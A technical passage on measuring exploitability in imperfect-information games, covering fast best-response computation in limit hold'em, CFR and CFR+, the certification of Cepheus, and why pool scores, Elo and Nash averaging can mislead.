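The second acceleration, which Johanson credits to Zinkevich and Waugh, uses the fact that only the order of the hands matters. The algorithm sorts the hands from weakest to strongest. For each of the responder's hands, it then needs only the total reach probability of the opponent's weaker hands, which lose, and the total for the stronger hands, which win. Moving one place up the list changes these totals only slightly, so the algorithm updates them instead of adding them up again. If several hands tie, two markers on the list show where the tied group starts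 and ends.

The players draw from the same deck, which complicates the totals. If the responder has the ace of spades, the opponent can't have it, so the totals must leave out every opponent hand that contains it. The algorithm handles this by also keeping a running total for each card.

In this small example, the deck has one ace, king, queen, jack and ten, the higher hand wins one chip, and each player can have only the five hands in the table. The weights are the opponent's reach probabilities in tenths. In the third and fourth columns, the first number is the total weight of all weaker or stronger hands, and the next two are subtracted to remove the hands that contain the responder's first and second card.

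| Responder's hand | Opponent's weight on the same hand | Weaker hands the opponent can have | Stronger hands the opponent can have | Value to the responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, jack | 1 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | 9 − 2 − 3 = 4 | −4 |
| King, ten | 2 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 | 7 − 5 − 0 = 2 | −1 |
| King, jack | 3 | 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 | 4 − 2 − 0 = 2 | −2 |
| Ace, queen | 2 | 6 − 0 − 1 = 5 | 2 − 2 − 0 = 0 | 5 |
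| Ace, king | 2 | 8 − 2 − 5 = 1 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |

The ace and queen beat three hands with a total weight of 6, but one of these, with a weight of 1, contains the queen, which leaves 5. The only stronger hand contains the ace, so the opponent can't have it. The ace and king are worth less than the ace and queen here, because they rule out almost every hand that they would beat. Without the correction for shared cards, they would look twice as valuable, with 8 against 4.

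When the algorithm subtracts one total for each of the responder's cards, it subtracts the responder's own hand twice, because that hand contains both cards. This makes no difference in this table, since a hand is neither weaker nor stronger than itself. It does matter when someone folds, because the payoff then depends on the total weight of all the hands the opponent could have. Suppose the responder has the king and jack. The algorithm starts with the total weight of 10, then subtracts 7 for the hands with a king and 4 for those with a jack. Both of those totals include the king-jack hand, so the algorithm adds its weight of 3 back once, which gives 10 − 7 − 4 + 3 = 2. This correction is called the inclusion-exclusion principle.

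With n possible hands, this evaluation takes a number of steps proportional to n instead of n². Sorting takes longer, in proportion to n log n, but the algorithm sorts only once after the river card and reuses that order for every showdown that follows. Johanson and colleagues found that the method, including the sorting, ran 7.7 times as fast as comparing all the pairs.

Other games allow similar savings for different reasons. In liar's dice, the players roll dice in secret and take turns bidding on how many dice in total show a particular face, until one of them challenges the last bid. The order of the rolls does not matter, and the outcome depends only on how many dice match the bid.

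Johanson and his co-authors describe the calculation for a version in which each player has two dice. They add up the opponent's reach probabilities separately for rolls with zero, one and two matching dice. They then work out what the responder earns with each number of matches, and give each roll the value for its number. Each player has 21 distinguishable rolls, so the usual equilibrium-finding method would go through the betting 441 times, once for each pair of rolls, while their vector method does the same work in one pass.

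### Merging equivalent suits

No suit in hold'em outranks another. Before the flop, two hearts have the same prospects as two spades of the same ranks, and Johanson puts the number of strategically different starting hands at 169, out of 1,326 in all. Suits can start to matter once cards are dealt to the table. If the three of spades appears there, the two of spades may be better than the two of hearts because it can help make a flush.

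The public cards have the same symmetry. There are 22,100 possible flops, but only 1,755 that differ by more than a renaming of the suits. The algorithm examines one flop from each group of equivalent flops and multiplies its value by the group's size. It does the same for the later cards, which makes the whole public tree 21.5 times smaller.

This works only if the policy being measured also treats equivalent situations alike. A program that played hearts more boldly than spades would break the symmetry between suits in the rules of poker. The merged calculation would then measure the program's play only in the situations chosen to represent each group, and could miss weaknesses in the others.

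### Splitting the work between processors

The best play after one flop does not depend on what happens after a different flop. The calculation for each flop needs only the vector of the opponent's reach probabilities at the start, and it returns a vector of values for the responder. Separate processors can therefore work on different flops without communicating until they finish.

Seven betting sequences before the flop lead to the flop. Four begin with a call, followed by zero to three raises, and the other three begin with a raise. With 1,755 flops, this gives 7 × 1,755 = 12,285 subgames for each position, or 24,570 in total. Johanson and colleagues needed about 4.5 minutes for each subgame, or 76 processor-days in total. With 72 processors, they finished in just over a day. Combining the results and working back to the start of the game took less than a minute.

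The first three accelerations reduce the amount of computation, while splitting the work only shortens the wait. The three act on different parts of the computation. If their estimated gains multiply in full, the combined gain is 110 × 7.7 × 21.5, or roughly 18,000. That product is only as reliable as the figure of 110, which is the least certain of the three.

Bowling and colleagues later used the same idea to compute their solution to the game, but they split the game tree one betting round later, which produced 110,565 subgames.

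### The first exact values

This method produced the exploitability figures quoted earlier, which Johanson and colleagues give as 1,163.48 mbb/g for always calling and 3,697.69 mbb/g for always raising, exact apart from rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

Neither policy's bets depend on its cards, so the best responder learns nothing about its hand from them. The responder still profits by putting in more money with good hands than with bad ones. Against a player who always raises, for example, the responder can fold the worst hands early and raise with the best.

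Such results need checking, because a small programming error could produce a plausible but wrong number. In 2007 a member of an online poker forum, writing as "mykey1961", had independently calculated how much an optimal opponent would win from a program that always raises. The value for always raising matched that figure after a conversion of units. Bowling and colleagues, who used the same technique to measure their solution, report that the technique had also passed tests on small games.

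The team measured more than three dozen policies, including several competition programs, using about ten processor-years. Bowling and colleagues still considered the calculation impractical for some programs, such as PsOpti4, an early University of Alberta program that takes too long to choose each action. The public tree removes repeated lookups, but the algorithm still needs the program's action for every hand in every public state.

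### Which games can use these shortcuts

The public tree helps most when the players share a lot of information and each has only a modest number of private possibilities. Johanson and his co-authors give two conditions for a solver that uses the same walk. Each chance event must be visible either to both players or to just one of them, and the actions available to a player must not depend on private chance events. The second condition gives every hand in a public state the same list of actions, so the algorithm can process all the hands together. Poker and liar's dice meet both conditions, and adding chance events to the model can sometimes make other games fit.

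Dark chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, does not suit the method. Zhang and Sandholm compare it with hold'em in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, which is about choosing moves during play. In hold'em, a public state (all the states that are possible given what both players openly know) contains at most about 1.6 million states, one for each way to deal the private cards. In dark chess, a single information set can contain 10 million states. Adding the states that the opponent might consider possible can bring the total to 10¹⁴ or more, which is still only part of one public state.

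A public state can be large even when each player knows almost everything. Zhang and Sandholm illustrate this with a simple game in which chance picks a whole number. If the number is 5, one player might learn that it is 4 or 5, and the other that it is 5 or 6. The first player has to allow for 4, in which case the second would think the number was 3 or 4 and have to allow for 3, and so on. This chain extends to every number in the game, so all of them belong to one public state. A walk through the public tree would process them together and gain very little, because most combinations of private information could never occur.

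The same difficulty arises in games where the players conceal their moves, such as phantom tic-tac-toe. Most of what happens is private, so the public tree has few useful divisions. Exact measurement is still possible if the game is small enough. The exp-a-spiel library from Rudolph and colleagues calculates exploitability in under two minutes on ordinary hardware for four such games, with 19 to 29 billion states each. Those games are about ten million times smaller than limit hold'em by the 2013 count. Programs like this remain rare because efficient code for large games is hard to write.

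The other accelerations also have requirements. Sorting works when payoffs depend only on how the players' private information ranks, and when that information is independent or nearly so, as with cards dealt from one deck. Johanson and colleagues describe other payoffs that allow a fast calculation, such as a sum of contributions from each player. If every pair of private holdings had its own unrelated payoff, the algorithm would have to examine every pair. Merging equivalent situations requires a symmetrical game, and the amount of symmetry limits the gain. A tic-tac-toe board has eight rotations and reflections, so merging equivalent positions can shrink the tree at most eightfold. Splitting the work requires a public tree with enough separate branches to keep the processors busy.

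No-limit hold'em has the same cards and the same kind of public tree as limit hold'em, so all four accelerations apply to it. But players can bet almost any amount up to all their chips, which creates an enormous number of betting sequences. Johanson gives about 10¹⁶⁰ strategically distinct decision points for the version played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, compared with about 10¹³ for limit hold'em. Even without any cards, the betting tree is too large to walk through.

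## When does low exploitability show that a game is solved?

A policy profile with an exploitability of exactly zero is an equilibrium, so finding one solves the game in an obvious sense. But researchers use "solved" in more than one sense. In large poker games, computers only get close to zero, so researchers also have to decide how close is enough to call the game solved.

### Three senses of "solved"

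Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three senses, for two-player zero-sum games in which both players see everything:

- A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know its value from the starting position.
- It is weakly solved if we also have a policy for each player that gets at least that value from the start, using reasonable resources.
- It is strongly solved if we have such policies for every legal position.

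The board game Hex is ultra-weakly solved. It can't end in a draw, and an extra move never hurts, so the first player must be able to win, but this argument doesn't show which moves win. The condition about resources keeps chess from counting as solved, because a search of the whole game tree would play perfectly but nobody could run it. For this condition, Allis had in mind a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move.

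A weak solution is a profile with zero exploitability, so it has the limits described earlier. For example, a weak solution of tic-tac-toe only has to draw, even if the opponent blunders into a lost position.

Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, proposed an intermediate sense of "solved". It covers every position that can arise if at least one player plays optimally, so a program can respond correctly to any mistake by its opponent. Unlike a strong solution, it leaves out positions that arise only after both players have made mistakes, which in Connect Four reduces the number of positions by a factor of about 9,000.

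### Why a poker position has no value of its own

The third sense breaks down when players have hidden information, but chance alone does not cause the problem. Bowling and colleagues mention hypergammon, a form of backgammon with three pieces a side, which Hugh Sconyers invented in 1993 and later strongly solved. The dice make the value of a position an average, but each position still has exactly one value.

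This is no longer true in Kuhn poker, where the first player has many optimal policies. Under policy A, for example, the first player never bets, and calls a bet every time with the king and a third of the time with the queen. Under policy B, the first player always bets the king, bluffs with the jack a third of the time, and checks the queen but calls with it two-thirds of the time. Both guarantee the game value of −1/18.

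Suppose the second player holds the queen and sees a check. Against policy A, the other card is equally likely to be the jack or the king, so checking in return is worth 0 on average. Against policy B, an opponent with the king would have bet, so the other card must be the jack and checking wins 1. The position is therefore worth 0 in one equilibrium and 1 in another, so "the value of the position" has no definite meaning. The first two senses avoid this problem because they concern only the start of the game.

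### Solving games without hidden information

When every position has one value, a computer can find those values by working backward from the end of the game. A position is won for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, drawn if no move wins but at least one draws, and lost otherwise.

James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four in 1988. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced a complete table of wins, draws and losses by applying these rules to whole sets of positions at once. The calculation took 47 hours on one processor core, and the table fills 89.6 GB. The first player can start in the centre column and force a win by the 41st disc.

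Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many for such a table. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) computed the value of all 3.9 × 10¹³ positions with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached those positions. To prove that one side can at least draw, they had to consider every move by the other side but find only one good move at each of that side's own turns, so they could skip most of the game. The stored proof contains about 10⁷ positions, and each represents a search of roughly 10⁷ more.

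The result is a weak solution. Neither side can force a win, and the program never loses. The proof may not show how to win after an opponent's mistake, because that information isn't needed to prove the draw.

A strong solution can also be used to check, in any position, whether a policy's move preserves the best available result. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses exact solvers in this way for Connect Four and Chomp. It distinguishes superhuman play (better results than people or strong programs get) from perfect play (an optimal move in every legal position). *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) breaks down the errors of Connect Four programs by phase of the game and by difficulty. It measures both how inaccurately a program evaluates positions and how much value its moves lose.

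These scores contain detail that exploitability lacks. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a deterministic policy that moves first in Connect Four can only have an exploitability of 0, 1 or 2. It is 2 if an opponent can beat the policy in a single obscure line, the same as if the policy lost every game. A policy can also make errors in many positions and still have zero exploitability, if its own moves never allow those positions to arise.

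### Counterfactual regret minimization

Poker solvers start with a poor policy for each player and improve both together. They can't solve one position at a time, because the value of a position depends on how both players act earlier. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a variant of which was used to solve limit hold'em.

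Regret is what a player could have gained, in hindsight, by using the single best fixed policy throughout. Suppose two programs play T rounds, updating their policies after each. Let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be their average policies, and ū₁ and ū₂ their average payoffs. The average regrets are then

R₁ = u₁(b₁(π̄₂), π̄₂) − ū₁ and R₂ = u₂(π̄₁, b₂(π̄₁)) − ū₂

In a zero-sum game, ū₁ and ū₂ cancel when we add the two lines, leaving the sum of the two best-response payoffs, which is NashConv. The exploitability of the average profile is therefore the mean of the two regrets, so it approaches zero as both regrets do.

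CFR tracks regret separately for each action at each information set, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially and tracking regret for every one would be impractical. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets, so the algorithm can reduce each local regret independently.

An iteration of CFR closely resembles the best-response walk described earlier. It weights end states by the same reach probabilities, which leave out the player's own earlier actions. The resulting values are called counterfactual because they assume that the player was trying to reach that point. CFR passes the average value under the player's current policy up the tree, whereas the best-response walk passes up the value of the best action. Each action's regret then increases by its value minus that average. In the next iteration,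 the player chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their regrets, or uniformly at random if there are none.

### What CFR+ changed

Oskari Tammelin described a faster variant of CFR in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014). Its most important change is to reset negative regrets to zero after every iteration. This example tracks one information set for two iterations, starting from equal probabilities.

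| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in iteration 1 (average 4) | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Regret in CFR | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Regret in CFR+ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Values in iteration 2 (always raising, average 1) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Regret in CFR | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| Regret in CFR+ | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Next probabilities in CFR | 0 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Next probabilities in CFR+ | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

Folding did better than the current policy in the second iteration. CFR+ starts folding immediately, while CFR doesn't fold until new gains offset the negative regret folding had already accumulated. After a long run of bad results, that could take thousands of iterations.

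*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) lists three more changes. CFR+ updates the players in turn instead of together, goes through the whole game on each iteration instead of sampling parts of it, and gives later iterations more weight in the average policy. In a small coin-matching game, CFR needed 3,539 iterations to reach an exploitability of 0.001, while CFR+ needed 343. In random games with 1,000 choices for each player, the averages were 510 for CFR and 83 for CFR+.

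The 2015 proof that CFR+ converges had a gap. It relied on the link between regret and exploitability derived above, which assumes that both players' regrets are computed from the same pairs of policies. But CFR+ updates the players in turn, so the second player's regret is computed against the first player's newer policy, and the average payoffs no longer cancel. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm constructed a sequence in which neither player has any regret but the average profile stays exploitable. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) repaired the proof by showing that each CFR+ update leaves the player's policy at least as good as before, which recovers the original bound.

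### How Cepheus was made and certified

Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets after equivalent suits are merged, several hundred times as many as the largest simplified version solved by 2012. Storing the regrets and the average policy as ordinary four-byte numbers would have taken 262 TB. Bowling and colleagues rounded the values to integers and sorted similar hands together, so that they could use each value to help predict the next and store only the prediction errors. This reduced the storage to 10.9 TB, spread over the disks of 200 machines.

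The rounding had to be fine enough to reach the target of 1 mbb/g but coarse enough for the rounded values to fit on the disks. Tammelin and colleagues tested this trade-off on Rhode Island hold'em, where four of the eleven settings they tried were too coarse to reach the target within 2,000 iterations.

The full computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, or about 900 core-years. It completed 1,579 iterations, averaging 61 minutes each. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

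Cepheus plays the current policy from the final iteration, although the convergence proofs cover the average policy. The team had noticed in smaller games that the current policy's exploitability also tended toward zero under CFR+, often faster than the average policy's. They computed an average policy for limit hold'em too, but discarded it after finding it more exploitable.

The proofs would have offered little reassurance anyway, because for a game of this size after 1,579 iterations, the general bound from 2015 allows an error of about a trillion times the range of possible payoffs. All the evidence that Cepheus is nearly optimal therefore comes from the exact best-response calculation, which evaluates the finished policy and is valid however that policy was produced.

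The calculation has to cover the full game. In their original paper, Zinkevich and colleagues reported a policy with an exploitability of only 2.2 mbb/g, but they measured it in an abstraction, a smaller version of poker that treats many different hands as the same. They warned that an opponent who distinguished those hands might still exploit the policy.

### The lifetime-of-play threshold

Bowling and colleagues call a game "essentially weakly solved" if a human lifetime of play could not establish with statistical significance that the policy falls short of an exact solution. They imagine someone who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, always using the best response and never making a mistake. That comes to

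200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 games

The result of a single game of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over n independent games, the standard deviation of the total grows to 5√n, while the expected winnings against a policy with exploitability ε grow to nε. A normally distributed total falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value about one time in 20. The perfect opponent therefore has a one-in-20 chance of failing to come out ahead when nε = 1.64 × 5√n, which gives

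ε = (1.64 × 5) / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds

or about 1 mbb/g. Cepheus is just below this. Over such a lifetime, its perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,500 big blinds, with a standard deviation of about 39,200, and would have a 6% chance of ending up behind.

Several parts of this threshold are conventional, including the 95% confidence level, which is standard in statistics. A stricter level would make the target easier to reach. Requiring 99% confidence would raise the threshold to about 1.5 mbb/g, because a larger flaw could then go unproven.

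"Could not establish" is also too strong. An ordinary significance test would reject the idea that Cepheus is perfect if its opponent finished more than 1.64 standard deviations ahead. The perfect opponent would finish about 1.54 standard deviations ahead on average, so the test would reject the idea in roughly 46% of lifetimes.

The threshold also depends on how many games a person can play in a lifetime. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, so 100 such players pooling their results would lower it to about 0.1 mbb/g, and a computer could play as many games in far less time. Methods that reduce the effect of luck, such as playing every deal twice with the positions swapped, would lower it further. Anyone with Cepheus's full policy can also calculate its exploitability without playing, which is how its makers know that it isn't perfect.

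The threshold is still a sensible standard for calling the remaining error negligible for human players. But it is specific to limit hold'em, and another game would need a threshold calculated from its own standard deviation and pace of play.

### Bracketing the dealer's advantage

The best responses to a profile's two strategies give a lower and an upper bound on the game value, and NashConv is the distance between these bounds. As dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average against any opponent. In the other position, it loses at most 89.7 mbb/g on average. The dealer's game value therefore lies between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. The width of this range is about twice Cepheus's exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g because exploitability is half of NashConv.

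The whole range lies above zero, which proves that the dealer has the advantage, as poker players had long believed. A much weaker program could have proved this. The best program before Cepheus, from 2012, had an exploitability of 37.113 mbb/g, so its range was about 74 mbb/g wide. That range must contain the true value, which is at least 87.7 mbb/g, so its lower end must have been above 13 mbb/g.

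Low exploitability is weaker evidence of how to play a particular hand. As dealer, Cepheus opens by just calling only 0.06% of the time, which supports the conventional advice to raise or fold. But Bowling and colleagues note that play may differ in other equilibria. Small errors in rare situations can also add little to exploitability. A player gets a pair of aces once in 221 deals. Even if Cepheus lost 0.4 big blinds each time by misplaying them, this would add only 1.8 mbb/g to its loss in that position, and its exploitability does not rule out an error of that size.

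### Larger games since 2015

*Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) found that CFR+ does relatively poorly when some actions are very bad mistakes. It introduced several significantly faster variants, one of which outperformed CFR+ in every game tested.

Despite these advances, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (November 2021) still described limit hold'em as the largest solved game with hidden information that people actually play. No-limit hold'em was the obvious next candidate, but its betting tree is too large for the exact best-response calculation that certified Cepheus. A program could in principle play no-limit almost perfectly, but this calculation could not be used to confirm it.

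## Why can a policy that does well against a pool of opponents still be exploitable?

When nobody can compute a best response to a program, its builders usually play it against each member of a chosen set of opponents, called the opponent pool, and average the results instead.

Call the members of the pool σ₁ to σₙ and give each a weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1. Let u(π, σ) be the average payoff of program π against opponent σ when they alternate positions. The pool score is an average over the chosen opponents:

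S(π) = Σ wⱼ u(π, σⱼ)

Exploitability is a maximum over every possible opponent:

exploitability(π) = max over all σ of −u(π, σ)

The members of the pool are some of those possible opponents, so

−S(π) ≤ max over the pool of −u(π, σⱼ) ≤ exploitability(π)

The worst result in a pool is therefore a lower bound on exploitability. If a program loses 50 mbb/g to some opponent, and luck doesn't explain the loss, then its exploitability is at least 50 mbb/g. If it beats every opponent in the pool, the bound is below zero, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

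A rock-paper-scissors pool might contain one player who always plays rock and two who always play scissors. A program that always plays rock ties once and wins twice against this pool, for an average of +2/3. But it loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 1, the worst possible. The uniform policy averages 0 against the same pool and has an exploitability of 0. Pool score therefore ranks the rock program above the uniform policy, even though the uniform policy does better in the worst case.

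No policy scores higher against this pool than always playing rock. A policy's average score against the three players equals its score against a single opponent who plays rock a third of the time and scissors two-thirds of the time, and rock is the best response to that opponent. Tuning a program to maximise its pool score means training a best response to the pool, and best responses are often highly exploitable.

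One opponent that always played paper would have exposed the problem. Every fixed policy has a deterministic best response, so testing it against a pool of all deterministic policies would give that policy's exact exploitability. Such a pool needs three players in rock-paper-scissors, but more than 10⁸⁶ in Leduc hold'em.

### Forty-three programs that play rock-paper-scissors

In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) compared the average and worst results of 43 programs, most of them from a tournament in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and a program gains one point for each round it wins and loses one for each round it loses. The programs can remember earlier rounds, so most of them look for patterns in the opponent's play.

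One of them, RussRocker4, averages +172 points a match, the eighth-best result of the 43, but it loses an average of 530 points to its worst opponent in the pool. RandBot, which chooses uniformly at random, averages 0.2 and comes 27th, but its worst result is a loss of 1.2.

RandBot's true exploitability is zero, so even the 1.2 is noise. The worst of 43 measured averages tends to be an unlucky one, so a pool's worst result is a reliable lower bound on exploitability only if there are enough matches to rule out luck.

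PiBot's worst result in the pool, a loss of 81, is far below its true exploitability. It plays a fixed sequence of moves derived from the digits of pi, so an opponent who knew the sequence would win all 1,000 rounds. No program in the pool was written to look for it.

Lanctot and colleagues also trained eight learning programs against each of the 43 and kept the best result for each. On average, these exploiters won 420 points, while the most damaging opponent already in the pool won 316. The pool therefore exposed about 75% of the weakness that the exploiters did, and the exploiters may have missed some too.

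Good results against a pool may not carry over even to similar opponents. One program won about 220 points a match when it was trained and tested against the whole pool of 43 programs, but 120 to 130 when it was trained against 33 of them and tested against the other ten.

### Cycles and ratings

Rock, paper and scissors form a cycle in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Every member of a cycle loses to another member, so each is exploitable by at least the amount of that loss. These losses appear in a full table of results but not in a single rating for each player.

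The best-known rating system is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. It predicts the probability that player i beats player j from the difference between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 9-to-1 favourite over C, so no set of ratings can make C the favourite over A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) states that Elo can reproduce a table of win probabilities exactly when, for every three players A, B and C, the logarithms of the odds for A against B, B against C and C against A add up to zero. If A is favoured over B, B over C and C over A, all three logarithms are positive, so their sum cannot be zero and Elo cannot reproduce the table.

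Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating and predicts an even contest for every pair, even though one always beats the other. Elo also makes wrong predictions for less extreme cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs, three of which form a cycle. The three are an independent program called Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one with its value network (which evaluates positions) and one with its policy network (which proposes moves).

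| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo against policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a multidimensional version of Elo that gives each player two extra numbers to describe the cyclic part of the results. It predicts 72%, 98% and 55% for the same matches, which is the right favourite in all three.

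People have also observed such cycles in games other than Go. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as examples.

### How copies of one opponent change a ranking

A policy's average score also depends on how often each kind of opponent appears in the pool. If one rock, one paper and one scissors player all meet each other, each averages zero. If a second scissors player joins, rock beats two of the four players, loses to one and ties with itself, for an average of +1/4. Paper drops to −1/4, and scissors stays at 0. Rock now has the highest average, though no player has changed how it plays. Balduzzi and colleagues give the same example with the favored player winning each matchup about 99% of the time, and point out that adding copies of a player also distorts Elo ratings.

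Exploitability is immune to this, because repeating an opponent can't change a maximum.

Copies can arise by accident, when several entrants build similar programs, or on purpose. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that compares language models on users' prompts. Anyone can submit any prompt any number of times, so someone could raise a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that suit it. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of adding as many as 1,000 nearly identical prompts and found that Elo ratings became steadily more skewed.

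Balduzzi and colleagues address this with Nash averaging, which treats the table of results as a game in which two people each choose a program from the pool and the better program wins. The game's equilibrium gives each program a probability of being chosen, and a program's rating is its average result against opponents drawn with those probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. With one rock, one paper and two scissors players, the probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The two scissors players split the probability that a single one would have, and all four ratings are zero.

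This fixes the problem of copies, but it doesn't add the opponents missing from the pool. Suppose the pool consists of a rock player, a scissors player and a uniform player. Rock beats scissors, and every other pairing is even. If we work in points for simplicity, the method puts half the weight on rock and half on the uniform player, and gives both a rating of zero. Rock has an exploitability of 1 and the uniform player has an exploitability of 0, but their ratings don't reflect this difference because the pool has no paper player.

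Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging is only as good as its data. Small changes in the data can also change its ratings sharply. In one of their three-player examples, a single match shifts from slightly unfavourable to slightly favourable for one player, and another player's rating drops abruptly from 0 to about −1.5 in log-odds, equivalent to an 18% chance of winning. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that when programs are scored on many tasks, the equilibrium may put all its weight on a few tasks, and users cannot mark some tasks as more important. It recommends voting methods instead, with each task treated as a voter that ranks the programs.

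*α-Rank* (2019) handles cycles differently, by modeling a population that keeps switching between strategies according to how they do against each other. It rates each strategy by its long-run share of the population. Marris and colleagues extended immunity to copies to games with any number of players, including games that aren't zero-sum.

All these methods rate programs only against the opponents someone has supplied, so some researchers measure exploitability separately. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* used α-Rank within each of more than 400 games, combined the rankings with a voting method, and then calculated exact exploitability in three small games. Its system had used matches against a series of opponents to develop a program component that guesses the hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions. An opponent who knows how the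 guessing works can mislead it, and switching the component on raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc hold'em and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice.

### The 2010 poker competition

After making it feasible to calculate the exact exploitability of serious poker programs, Johanson and colleagues compared it with match results. They obtained seven entrants from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and set each one's exploitability beside its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program.

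| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

The first four programs are within 7 mbb/g of each other in the middle column, but their exploitability ranges from 135 to 300. Rockhopper beat both versions of Hyperborean by at most a few mbb/g, and its exploitability was more than twice theirs.

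PULPO, the deliberately unsafe program that won the bankroll event, lost only 9 mbb/g to Rockhopper. It plays a deterministic policy, so an opponent who knew the policy could infer a lot about its hand from every bet, but no opponent in the competition was equipped to take advantage of this.

Each result against Rockhopper is also a lower bound on exploitability, but these bounds are weak. Littlerock's loss gives a bound of about 77, less than a fifth of its true exploitability. For Hyperborean.IRO, the bound is about 3 and the true exploitability is 135.

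### Matches against a nearly perfect opponent

Adding stronger opponents seems a natural way to improve a pool. Bowling and colleagues could add almost the strongest possible opponent, their own program Cepheus, which they played against a series of older programs.

Luck strongly affects the results of such matches. After 100,000 ordinary games, the 95% confidence interval would extend 31 mbb/g either way, which is more than Cepheus won from almost any of these programs. The researchers therefore played each deal twice, with the positions swapped. Most matches ran for two million games, but they stopped the one against PsOpti4 at 40,000 because that program is so slow.

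| Program | Year | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) | Loss to a best response (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | 74.9 ± 23.7 | not calculated |
| Hyperborean 2007 | 2007 | 27.4 ± 2.9 | 298.1 |
| Polaris 2007 | 2007 | 26.2 ± 3.0 | 275.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 2008 | 22.5 ± 2.7 | 266.8 |
| Polaris 2008 | 2008 | 22.2 ± 2.6 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 2009 | 18.9 ± 2.6 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 2010 | 10.8 ± 2.5 | 135.4 |
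| Hyperborean 2011 | 2011 | 8.0 ± 2.4 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 9.2 ± 2.6 | 37.1 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost only 18.9 mbb/g to Cepheus, but a best response would have won 440.8 mbb/g from it, about 23 times as much. It did slightly better in the matches than the previous year's programs, though the difference is within the margin of error, and yet it was the most exploitable program in the table. Its builders had solved a simplified version of the game in separate fragments and joined the results, a technique called strategy grafting. This let them represent the game in more detail, which helped in ordinary play but gives no guarantee about the worst case.

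CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011 lost the same amount to Cepheus, within the margin of error, but their exploitability was 37 and 106, respectively. Both used the same simplified version of poker, but CFR-BR is the policy within it that has the lowest exploitability in the full game.

Cepheus is a poor detector of weaknesses because, like the uniform player in rock-paper-scissors, it does not play to exploit its opponents. Similarly, the king-only policy in Kuhn poker has an exploitability of 1/4 of a chip, but against an optimal opponent it gets −1/18 in the first position and +1/18 in the second, the same as a perfect player. Never bluffing and never calling with a queen loses it nothing until an opponent adapts. Real poker programs also make mistakes that lose money to an optimal opponent, and a match against Cepheus can reveal only those.

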